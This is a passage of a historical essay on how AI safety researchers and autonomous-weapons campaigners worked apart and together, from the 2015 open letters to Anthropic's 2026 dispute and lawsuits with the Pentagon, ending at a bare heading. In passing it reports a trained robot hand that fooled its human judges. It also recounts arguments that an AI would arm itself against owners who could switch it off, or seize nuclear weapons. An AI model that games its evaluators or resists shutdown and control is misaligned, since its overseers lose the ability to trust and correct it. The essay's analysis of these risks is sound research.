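The separation may still have been sensible. A ban on autonomous weapons would do nothing about a dangerous AI in a company's data centre, and a general could still order a massacre even if researchers had a perfect theory of AI goals. The two problems also need different skills, and an institute with eight staff could not have done much for diplomacy in Geneva. Diplomats find it easier to agree on a narrow subject, and in 2013 many of them would have stopped listening if a campaigner had moved from robot sentries to superintelligence. On the safety side, Shulman and Armstrong had considered drones and gave a reason in their abstract for working on something else.

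These are good arguments for having separate organisations, but they don't justify ignorance of each other's work. Reading a dozen papers would have taken either group a few days. Division of labour succeeds because somebody combines the results, and between 2009 and 2014 Tomasik was one of the few people who tried.

Collaboration between the two fields would most clearly have helped with verification. An inspector has to find out what a program does when its owner would prefer to keep that secret, whether the program runs in a drone or in a research laboratory. ICRAC had physicists who understood arms control, and the AI safety field had people who understood software, but neither group had enough of both kinds of expertise.

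## Attempts to join the two concerns, 2015 to 2024

After 2014, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried harder than any other organisation to work on both subjects. The non-profit's founders include the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2015, FLI helped produce an open letter on each subject, about six months apart.

### The two letters of 2015

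The January letter followed a private conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Tallinn paid for the conference, according to CRASSH's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Galef announced the letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). In the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (FLI, 2015), the signatories called for more research on making AI systems do what people want but asked nothing of governments. The letter does not mention weapons, although an attached list of research topics included whether autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war.

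CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories, and the number of signatories later passed 11,000. Many people from the older debates signed, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Goertzel, Omohundro, Hibbard and Stephen Reed, who had brought Cyc and DARPA into discussions on the SL4 mailing list in 2002. DeepMind's three founders also signed, as did Horvitz and Selman, whose Asilomar panel had doubted in 2009 that an intelligence explosion was likely.

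The July letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had also signed the January letter. He and another AI researcher, Toby Walsh, announced the July letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that FLI had helped to organise it.

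The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It argued that such weapons would be feasible within years and would need no rare materials, so they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", available to terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. It also warned that AI weapons could turn the public against AI in general. Nearly all of these concerns are about misuse, and the letter does not discuss machines with goals of their own.

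Going by the names in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, a copy of the July letter, the people who signed both letters include Russell, Horvitz, Hinton, LeCun, Musk, Hawking and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) adds CSER co-founder Huw Price, a philosopher. Stephen Goose, who ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch, also signed the July letter. Portside's copy lists only a few dozen of more than 15,000 signatories, so it does not show whether Yudkowsky or Bostrom signed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) later counted 20,171 signatories, of whom 2,981, or about one in seven, were AI or robotics researchers.

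FLI does not seem to have explained why it kept the letters separate, but their origins and demands suggest a reason. The January letter summarized a conference of researchers who wanted more research, and a scientist could sign it without opposing any government or customer, whereas signing the July letter meant taking a side on a treaty. A combined letter would probably have lost signatures from people who thought killer robots were urgent and superintelligence was far-fetched, and from people who thought the opposite. The disadvantage of separate letters was that thousands of people could endorse both causes without anyone having to say how they were related.

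Defence analysts objected to the July letter's vagueness. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2015) pointed out that governments did not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. At that year's UN meeting, some participants had argued that existing systems qualified, while Britain held that such weapons "do not and may never" exist. The letter covers armed quadcopters that search for people who meet set criteria, for example, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. However, it does not define "offensive", and the same robot gun can guard a border or support an invasion.

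### "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017, during another round of UN meetings, Russell and FLI tried a different approach and released a short film called "Slaughterbots". In it, tiny drones recognise a person's face, fly to their head and set off a small explosive charge. The drones are built for armies, but terrorists soon get them and use them to commit massacres around the world. The film had over two million views within about a month.

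The best-known criticism came from Paul Scharre of CNAS, a former Army Ranger who had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film great propaganda but a failed argument. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that the film relied on four doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody would have an effective defence, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise large coordinated attacks.

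Russell and his colleagues answered point by point. Scharre replied, in a piece that CNAS (2018) excerpted, that people who agree about what a technology can do may still disagree about how institutions will react to it. He accepted that the drones were feasible and reported some early evidence for the other side. Armed groups, he noted, had just sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi tanker, and he expected more such attacks.

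Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, estimated the cost of a massacre by drones. If a drone costs $100, half of the drones succeed, and delivery doubles the price, each death costs $400, so 100,000 deaths cost $40 million. That is comparable to the price of a nuclear warhead, without the billions needed to develop one. The estimate depends heavily on the success rate. If nets, jamming and closed windows cut it to one in fifty, each death costs $10,000 and the same massacre costs $1 billion, which a state could still afford but hardly any terrorist group could.

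The war in Ukraine has since made cheap drones look far more dangerous. A later LessWrong post, *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, puts the price of an armed drone at $500 and attributes 80 per cent of that war's casualties to drones. One reader objected that a rifle or a truck is an easier way to kill random civilians. So far both sides of the 2017 argument have been partly right. Governments do mass-produce small killer drones, but mainly for the battlefield, and people have flown most of them by remote control. No terrorists are known to have used an autonomous swarm as they do in the film.

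### Autonomous weapons as a rehearsal for AGI

Aguirre's 2020 post argued that someone worried about extinction should work on weapons, an argument the letters and the film had not made. He wrote it because he had the strong impression that many effective altruists were sceptical. He listed parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI, such as races, secrecy, government involvement and the difficulty of predicting what a system will do. In both cases, he wrote, early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent and later ones because they are competent. This is a good reply to the view that Human Rights Watch and MIRI feared different machines, since they may have feared the same machines at different stages.

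Aguirre's main argument was that negotiating limits on autonomous weapons would help governments practise for negotiating limits on AGI. Keeping AGI safe will probably require rival military powers to agree on limits, and the institutions for that will take time to build. Existing bodies that discuss AI, such as the OECD, leave out military questions to make agreement easier. Autonomous weapons are the easiest place to start because they are unpopular with the public and with AI researchers, and few companies yet make money from them. Aguirre would have banned small anti-personnel drones first, which he thought easy to abuse and of little use to major powers, and left automated missile defences alone.

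That starting point weakens the rehearsal, because great powers learn little about giving up something they want very much by giving up a weapon they hardly want. They may want AGI more than any weapon in history. A treaty on weapons they value would be better practice but much harder to get. Failure also sets a precedent. *Does AI Safety (and the Effective Altruist Technocracy) Need More of a Grassroots?*, a 2017 blog post about another FLI letter to the UN, expressed the fear that governments would reject a ban and adopt something too weak to help. By 2024, ten years of UN talks had produced no treaty.

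Scharre took a middle position on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020). He considered the stakes "certainly not existential", unless someone connected autonomy to the launch of nuclear weapons. But he thought anyone worried about advanced AI should value the practice of reaching an agreement, even if the particular rules did not matter much, because cooperation depends on people who know each other. He gave the example of the landmine campaigners who went on to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

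### Replies from the safety community

Several LessWrong members answered Aguirre at length. One, whom he addressed as Ben, thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from efforts to do science and engineering or to sell profitable services, in which case a treaty about warfare might be the wrong tool. Ben also doubted that a human in the loop would change much if that person sat in an office clicking "confirm" without understanding the machine's reasons. He feared that an ineffective treaty would use up the goodwill of governments and companies, and that AI companies would resist later rules because they had learned to expect bad ones.

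Aguirre doubted that there was a fixed amount of goodwill, and thought that one agreement usually makes the next one easier. Scharre's landmine example supports him, but only for goodwill among campaigners and diplomats. Ben was talking about trust between regulators and the people they regulate, which a badly written treaty could damage even if relations among diplomats improved.

Another member, Oliver, believed that most regulation does more harm than good and wanted far stronger evidence before anyone lobbied for more. He particularly disliked FLI's viral films. Because FLI worked on both subjects, he argued, any exaggeration about drones would make people trust it less when it wanted laws on AGI. Aguirre replied that arms control treaties were a better comparison than ordinary regulation. He praised the treaty against biological weapons for preventing an arms race and keeping the biotechnology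 industry from getting a terrible reputation. The Soviet Union broke that treaty, however, so it is a mixed precedent for AI.

A third objection was that a ban would come too late. Farms, universities and delivery companies develop software that lets drones navigate on their own, and anyone can attach a bomb to a quadcopter. Aguirre accepted this, but thought amateurs were much less dangerous than major powers racing openly to build such weapons.

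Kyle Bogosian, who also writes as kbog, argued in a 2017 post, *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, that effective altruists should not campaign against autonomous weapons. In *On AI weapons* (kbog, 2019), he weighed their effects one by one and concluded that they were slightly more likely to do good than harm. He thought that campaigns against them mostly reached engineers in Western democracies and so weakened the armies he wanted to be strong. In his view, the neglected question was who would control such weapons in a power struggle within a country, which had also worried Drexler in 1986.

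The essay is less reassuring about AGI than its conclusion suggests. Bogosian conceded that an arms race over AI weapons "would probably increase the risk of misaligned AGI", but he hoped that armies would pay for better testing, because their systems kill people and have to be reliable. Armies do have that incentive, but they also buy weapons in a hurry, and the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had been through years of military testing. For somebody who thinks misaligned AGI could kill everyone, the added risk ought to outweigh most of the benefits he lists.

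### Accidents between machines

Scharre disagreed with Russell about terrorists, but he had his own reason to worry about autonomous weapons. He thought armies want to keep control of their weapons, because a weapon is no advantage if it fails or the enemy hacks it. But control can fail when two armies' machines meet. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, he compared this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped to push the Dow Jones index down by about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody can call a halt between two hostile armies.

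Aguirre thought that competition would make such accidents more likely. A commander wants to know what a weapon will do, but an enemy who can predict it can also trick it. Each side therefore has a reason to make its machines faster and less predictable, until neither side's officers can foresee or stop a clash. Engineers can look in advance for errors such as a drone mistaking a hoe for a rifle. But when two fleets clash, they may start a war that neither government wanted even if every machine works as designed.

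He used this danger to answer the argument that robots save soldiers' lives. Suppose a war between human armies would kill *N* soldiers and a nuclear war would kill *M* people. Sending machines instead would save up to *N* lives but raise the chance of nuclear war by *d*. If *d* × *M* is greater than *N*, the expected deaths from nuclear war outnumber the lives saved. With 50,000 soldiers and a billion nuclear deaths, the threshold for *d* is 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

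The conclusion depends on the assumption that *d* is positive. In *On AI Weapons*, Bogosian allowed that autonomous weapons might make conflicts start and escalate more quickly, but also thought that governments would find it easier to overlook the loss of robots than the deaths of a crew. If he is right that the second effect is larger, the same arithmetic overwhelmingly favors autonomous weapons. Nobody has measured *d*, and past wars offer little evidence because large fleets of autonomous weapons have never faced each other.

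Aguirre suggested that a commenter who worked on technical AI safety consider the problem of machines that must be predictable to their owners but not to their enemies, which seems a natural subject for both fields. The commenter had found the post fairly persuasive but did not expect it to affect his research, since alignment was already his goal. Another commenter replied that secure systems depend on behaviour their builders understand, and that in AGI alignment an adversarial environment would mean things were already "far past having been lost". He hoped that Aguirre could now "lay this research question to rest and move on".

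That is a reasonable answer if there will be one superintelligence and its makers have to get its goals right before it has any rivals. It works less well when several companies and countries have comparable systems, as they do now. The researchers disagreed largely because they expected different futures, as Brown and Clemmensen had on the Extropians list in 1999.

### An AI that seeks military power

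Some writers started instead from the theory of AGI and asked what it implied for war. In April 2015, between the two letters, the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* published *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015), which relied on Vinge, Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Eshelman and Derrick warned that an AI might save resources by shutting down a power grid that it hardly used but people depended on. They noted that US Cyber Command, which defends military networks, concentrated on human hackers and hostile states, with no explicit focus on artificial agents.

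The article proposed that the Defense Department set up a working group on such agents, and called for research on how to write ethics into machine logic. This argument appeared strikingly early for a military journal, but the article hardly touches on weapons. It treats AI as an intruder in the network, like a very clever computer worm, and not as something the department might buy and arm. In 2018 the Pentagon did open a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but its main job was to speed up the armed forces' use of AI.

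In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger applied Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources to war. They argued that an AI with a goal that covers the whole Earth, even a kind one, has possible enemies: governments, rival research teams, other AIs, and its own owners, who could switch it off. To be secure, it must be able to defeat them, so it will build the means to do so. An AI meant to protect everybody might therefore spend its early stages preparing for war. Movements founded on love or equality have sometimes done the same.

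Turchin and Denkenberger thought safety researchers had overlooked this because those researchers expected the first superintelligence to be so far ahead that it would win without a fight. The pair expected closer races. They calculated that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random moments within one year, the first two would be only about eight hours apart. They admitted that most AI teams were not trying to build AGI. With five teams, the average gap would be two months, which could be a decisive lead if AI then improved as fast as they feared. They also argued that a military project would have an early advantage, because it would have a state's help and no need to hide, but that its AI would have distorted values.

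The argument depends on Turchin and Denkenberger's very broad definition of militarisation, which covers any means of killing an opponent or changing his will without negotiation, including hacking. An AI could militarise in this sense without ever using a tank or a drone. They also reported Roman Yampolskiy's view that an AI would avoid building its own forces, because people would notice, and would more likely seize existing nuclear weapons or make something small, perhaps biological. If he is right, large networked robot armies would give a hostile AI more to seize, much as Leitl had warned in 2000. Turchin and Denkenberger did not pursue this because they explicitly set aside robots controlled by narrow AI, so their chapter connects alignment with war but not with the weapons that campaigners wanted to ban.

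### The complaint that superintelligence gets the attention

By 2024 Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues were making the opposite complaint. Their paper *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, presented at a leading machine learning conference, argued that AI weapons had received comparatively little attention beside superintelligent AGI, though the danger was nearer and required fewer assumptions. They gave no counts of papers or funding to support the comparison. They had better evidence that the weapons were arriving, citing a survey that had found at least 24 models of loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, in 16 countries.

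Most critics of autonomous weapons had argued that the machines would kill the wrong people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that the weapons would kill no more civilians than soldiers do. They still expected, as Asaro had, that governments would fight more readily when they risked machines instead of soldiers. If robots halved the deaths in each war but there were three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half. Better AI could help with the problem Sharkey raised, recognising civilians, but it makes this one worse. The argument implies that armies should keep their own soldiers in danger so that governments remain reluctant to fight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues accepted this, and recommended that no army send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence.

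They also wanted published standards for levels of autonomy, access for journalists and independent monitors, and university rules on military work. They disagreed with many people in AI safety about computer chips. American export controls at the time applied to chips that performed more than 4,800 trillion operations a second, while the computer in one advanced military drone performed 100 trillion. Controlling the most powerful chips therefore does almost nothing to stop killer drones, and they feared that governments would needlessly restrict research and researchers' travel. The same controls make more sense for AI safety, because the most capable general systems need huge numbers of powerful chips. Each group could therefore support a policy that the other considered useless or harmful, even though both understood the technology.

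### Whether anything changed

It is hard to find a research agenda that these efforts changed. The clearest evidence is that the safety researcher who found Aguirre persuasive still expected to carry on as before. Several years after they appeared, Bogosian's 2019 essay and Aguirre's 2020 essay were still the prominent posts on the EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon* topic page. Safety researchers also had little contact with the engineers whose methods an army would need to test an autonomous weapon. The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), by Francis Rhys Ward, introduced specialists in certifying autonomous systems and researchers on superhuman AI to the basics of each other's work and urged them to collaborate.

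Nobody seems to have published figures showing whether money moved between the two fields. Musk gave FLI $10 million for research soon after the January letter, and nearly all of the 37 projects it funded that summer were about making AI reliable or beneficial in general. The clearest change in spending is probably that FLI, an organisation concerned with extinction, put staff and money into advocacy on weapons, which others in its movement considered a distraction.

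The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gained more than the safety field did. It welcomed the July letter for "swelling the ranks" of its movement. Critics had accused campaigners of believing in science fiction, so thousands of AI researchers were useful allies. But signing took little effort, and most of the people who signed both letters went back to their own work, while Russell, Aguirre and Tegmark kept working on both subjects for years. In 2024 Simmons-Edler and three colleagues raised the alarm again; three of the four worked in a neurobiology department at Harvard.

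## What AI safety researchers missed about military use

AI safety researchers can fairly be faulted for missing a point if people who worked on autonomous weapons made it at the time, if it later mattered, and if knowing it would have changed the safety researchers' work. The first condition rules out hindsight, and the third avoids blaming researchers who knew about a problem but had good reason to work on another. Three points might meet all the conditions: that operators trust machines too much, that weak systems can do great harm while working as ordered, and that states can press developers to drop their limits.

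### Operators who trust the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. The Patriot shootings of 2003 are the standard military example. On 23 March an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Ten days later another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two shootings, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired a missile at the radar and wrecked it.

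The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado, which the system had classified as an anti-radar missile. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

That training made sense for a heavy missile attack, as the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the system mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

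In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published allegations of the same habit on a much larger scale. Six Israeli intelligence officers said that software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that the software was right about 90 per cent of the time. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

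The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot verify either account, because the officers are anonymous and the army has not released its records. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, though, because the army could have required an independent check that officers completed in 20 seconds.

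In both cases a human was nominally in the loop. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for a podcast in October 2025, retells a case in which the human made a difference. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five American missiles and decided it was false, partly because a real first strike would have used far more. His reasoning did not depend on the warning system, whereas the Patriot crew had no independent reason to doubt theirs and hardly enough time to find one in 20 seconds.

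Scharre also described VRYAN, a Soviet system meant to predict a surprise attack. KGB agents filled it with worthless reports because their superiors rewarded them for reporting. The officers in the Lavender story likewise said that commanders kept demanding more targets.

People who studied weapons had made the point early. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, wrote about automation bias in 2004 and used the Patriot shootings as an example, and Singer described the operator's half-second veto in 2009. AI safety researchers usually worried that a brilliant machine would persuade its keeper to do what it wanted, but the Patriot crew had gone along with their system without any persuasion. In 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations and persuaded two people to let him out.

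Knowing this literature would have changed some of the work on AI safety. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. One simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball, and the human judges approved. The researchers noticed and reported this, and others in the field were already studying how people could supervise systems they could not fully check. Safety researchers therefore found part of the problem on their own, about thirteen years after Cummings. They would have learned sooner from this literature that a person's approval is weak evidence when that person is busy, short of time and used to the machine being right.

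### Weak systems that work as ordered

The officers who described Lavender's mistakes also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes that might kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander. The army denied having such a policy. If the officers are right, most of the civilians killed died in strikes that stayed within limits people had set, not because of a software error.

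The software made choosing targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that intelligence staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that another system, the Gospel, had produced 100 in a day. The human limit that Gubrud saw on the pace of arms races had also applied to choosing what to bomb, and removing it did not require general AI.

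Sharkey, Asaro and Human Rights Watch had all warned about machines well short of human intelligence, and the danger they described plainly mattered. It is much less clear whether their warnings would have changed the safety researchers' work. Yudkowsky, Shulman and Armstrong had all deliberately set weak systems aside. Someone who thinks that misalignment could kill eight billion people can be appalled by the reports from Gaza and still continue the same research.

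Leaving the question of customers to somebody else was easier to justify for a university researcher in 2010 than for a safety researcher at a company with products to sell. By 2024, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were helping to build what the customers bought. Training a model on human approval, for example, was a safety method before it became the basis of a commercial chatbot. It makes a model follow instructions from its users, which may include an army.

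### How three companies changed their rules

The companies began with stricter rules than they have now. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google's software helped the Pentagon to find objects in drone footage. In an open letter that Suchman and Asaro helped to write, ICRAC supported the employees and asked Google to leave the project, promise not to develop military technologies, and support a treaty against autonomous weapons.

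Google decided not to renew the contract. That June it published principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that broke international norms, though it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. In February 2025 it removed the list of forbidden uses. Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, was one of the two executives who announced the change. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and promised human oversight and respect for international law.

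OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company dropped the phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. By the end of that year it was working with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones.

Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI largely over safety, loosened its rules too. In June 2024 it began letting selected government agencies use its model, Claude, to analyse foreign intelligence, but still forbade weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its terms for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations.

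AI companies came to work with the military without any government having to threaten them. Rivalry with China, the war in Ukraine and the prospect of large contracts probably explain most of this cooperation. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which used records that The Intercept had sued to obtain, described the four companies' relationship with the military as intimate.

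### Anthropic's two limits

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

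Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law had not been written with AI in mind. Sharkey, who was not selling the technology, had made much the same argument about weapons in 2007. Both versions have the same weakness, because they no longer apply once the technology becomes reliable enough. Amodei accepted this, and wrote publicly that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

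The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their officers run the armed forces within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is true, the Pentagon had reason to object, because there is no time to call a supplier when a missile is half a minute away. But the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the two limits, and the company had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

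The word "lawful" also permits more than it seems to. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate" human judgement. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior officers say they want a human in the loop, but that this is not official policy.

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that the company's concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that the company is a security risk and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February.

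The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal. It said it had the same concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the terms it published allowed all lawful purposes. They barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Department policy does not require a human in the loop, and the department can rewrite it, so the Pentagon still decides whether human control is required. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. But OpenAI was still working with the Pentagon, and could argue that the influence this gave it was worth more than a stricter clause in a cancelled contract.

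### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that the California case concerned a defence procurement law and the Washington case a separate law on supply chain security. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in California. Two weeks later the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the supply chain law while it considered the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). The country was then at war with Iran. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges, who weighed the financial harm to one company against interference with how the armed forces obtain "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

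On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The Pentagon's official reason for the designation, given in a four-page memo by Michael, was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a deployed model, shut it down or see what users typed. Government lawyers then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and cited a lack of trust instead. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

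Four weeks later the Washington court ruled the other way by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It thought weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Neither court decided whether Claude, or any other model, should control a weapon.

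On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reported that 17 former officials, including two national security advisers, supported the request. They complained that the Pentagon had not reconciled its demand for lethal autonomous weapons with its promise to follow international law. The case was still open in mid-November, and no decision on a rehearing is known to have followed by early December. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon had planned to move all its classified work off Claude by October.

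### The warning about a docile tool

Yudkowsky had warned in 2002 that commanders would want a tool and would alter an AI that refused to fight. He was right about what a military customer would want, but he had imagined the AI refusing, and in 2026 Anthropic refused instead. The company's limits existed only in a contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. It also intended its national security versions of Claude to refuse less than the public ones. In 2025 some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had failed because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked to fix this, but government lawyers still brought it up repeatedly in the lawsuit, and the government would object more strongly to an AI that refused orders in a war.

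Yudkowsky had also assumed that the hard part would be getting a general to understand the difference between a mind and a tool. Hegseth seems to have understood Anthropic's worry well enough to call it reasonable, but he rejected it because he thought the decision was his.

The people who worked on weapons did not quite predict that a state would punish a company for keeping a limit, so it is harder to say that safety researchers missed this danger because they ignored that work. Sparrow had predicted that military competition would wear down the requirement for human approval, and ICRAC had argued in 2018 that companies should stay out of military work. The closest warnings came from the futurists' own circle or from outsiders. Hibbard wrote in 2003 that governments would choose the values of their AIs whatever researchers wanted. World of Weird Things' *so much for the three laws of robotics…*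 (December 2009) observed that defence agencies paid for much of AI research and that friendliness was unlikely to be their priority.

Still, safety researchers could have adopted the weapons campaigners' remedy of rules that bind every company. ICRAC had wanted Google to support a treaty as well as make a promise, because a treaty would also bind Google's competitors. A company that keeps a limit alone can lose the contract to a rival, as Anthropic did. If Congress banned a use, "all lawful uses" would exclude it for every supplier. Congress has begun to consider the subject, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step in July.

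This affects a strategy that many people in AI safety had supported, in which careful developers stay at the front of the field so they can set its standards. Anthropic is the best-known example. The strategy works only if a leading developer can keep its rules when a powerful customer objects. Helen Toner, who runs a Washington research centre on emerging technology, told Wiblin in 2025 that some people worried about extinction also prefer few developers, because a small number are easier to coordinate and regulate. With fewer rivals, Anthropic would have had more bargaining power in February 2026, since Hegseth could not have pointed to other vendors. But he would also have had a better reason to use the Defense Production Act.

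### The case for the safety researchers

Safety writers had considered government involvement. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discussed the possibility that a state might nationalise an AI project that seemed close to success. Shulman and Armstrong studied arms races between states. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a widely read essay that the American government would take charge of AGI development within a few years. The threat to use the Defense Production Act resembled what they had described, on a smaller scale. But they had mostly imagined a government acting because it had recognised the importance of superintelligence, whereas in 2026 the government wanted fewer restrictions on a product it had been using for more than a year.

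Nobody could have prepared in detail, either. Congress passed one of the two laws at issue in the lawsuits in 2010 and the other in 2018, so even a procurement lawyer at the Singularity Institute in 2009 could not have studied them. The institute's few employees also had good reason to leave weapons to the people who already studied them.

Research on misalignment also helped Anthropic in the dispute. Partly because its staff had tested how models fail, the company could say that Claude was unfit to control weapons. The judge accepted as undisputed that such models can depart from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Without that research, Amodei would have had little more than a moral objection. The evidence did not persuade the Pentagon, but it helped show that the limit had a technical basis.

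The shortage of people is a weaker explanation for this neglect after about 2020, when safety researchers had money, hundreds of colleagues and jobs inside the companies that armies wanted to hire. Some had begun writing company policies on dangerous abilities. Anthropic's first such policy, in 2023, set out what the company would do if a model could help terrorists make biological weapons or act dangerously by itself, but not what it would do if a government wanted the model without restrictions.

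The two communities also remained separate once the dispute began. By the end of April, more than a dozen groups had filed briefs in the Washington case, including civil liberties organisations, former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. The docket in Clearinghouse lists no brief from ICRAC, Human Rights Watch, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, MIRI or the Future of Life Institute. The legal questions concerned free speech and procurement, which may be why these groups did not file. But one of the two limits that had started the dispute barred AI from killing without human control, a restriction ICRAC had sought since 2009.

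## What the autonomous weapons campaign missed about general AI

Since 2014, the campaign's diplomacy has concerned weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and its absence from the Anthropic lawsuits was consistent with that. Government agencies had used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis, which comes before anyone chooses a target. General-purpose models entered the armed forces at that earlier stage. Judged by the same test as the AI safety researchers, campaigners are most open to criticism for paying so little attention to it.

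### The talks in Geneva

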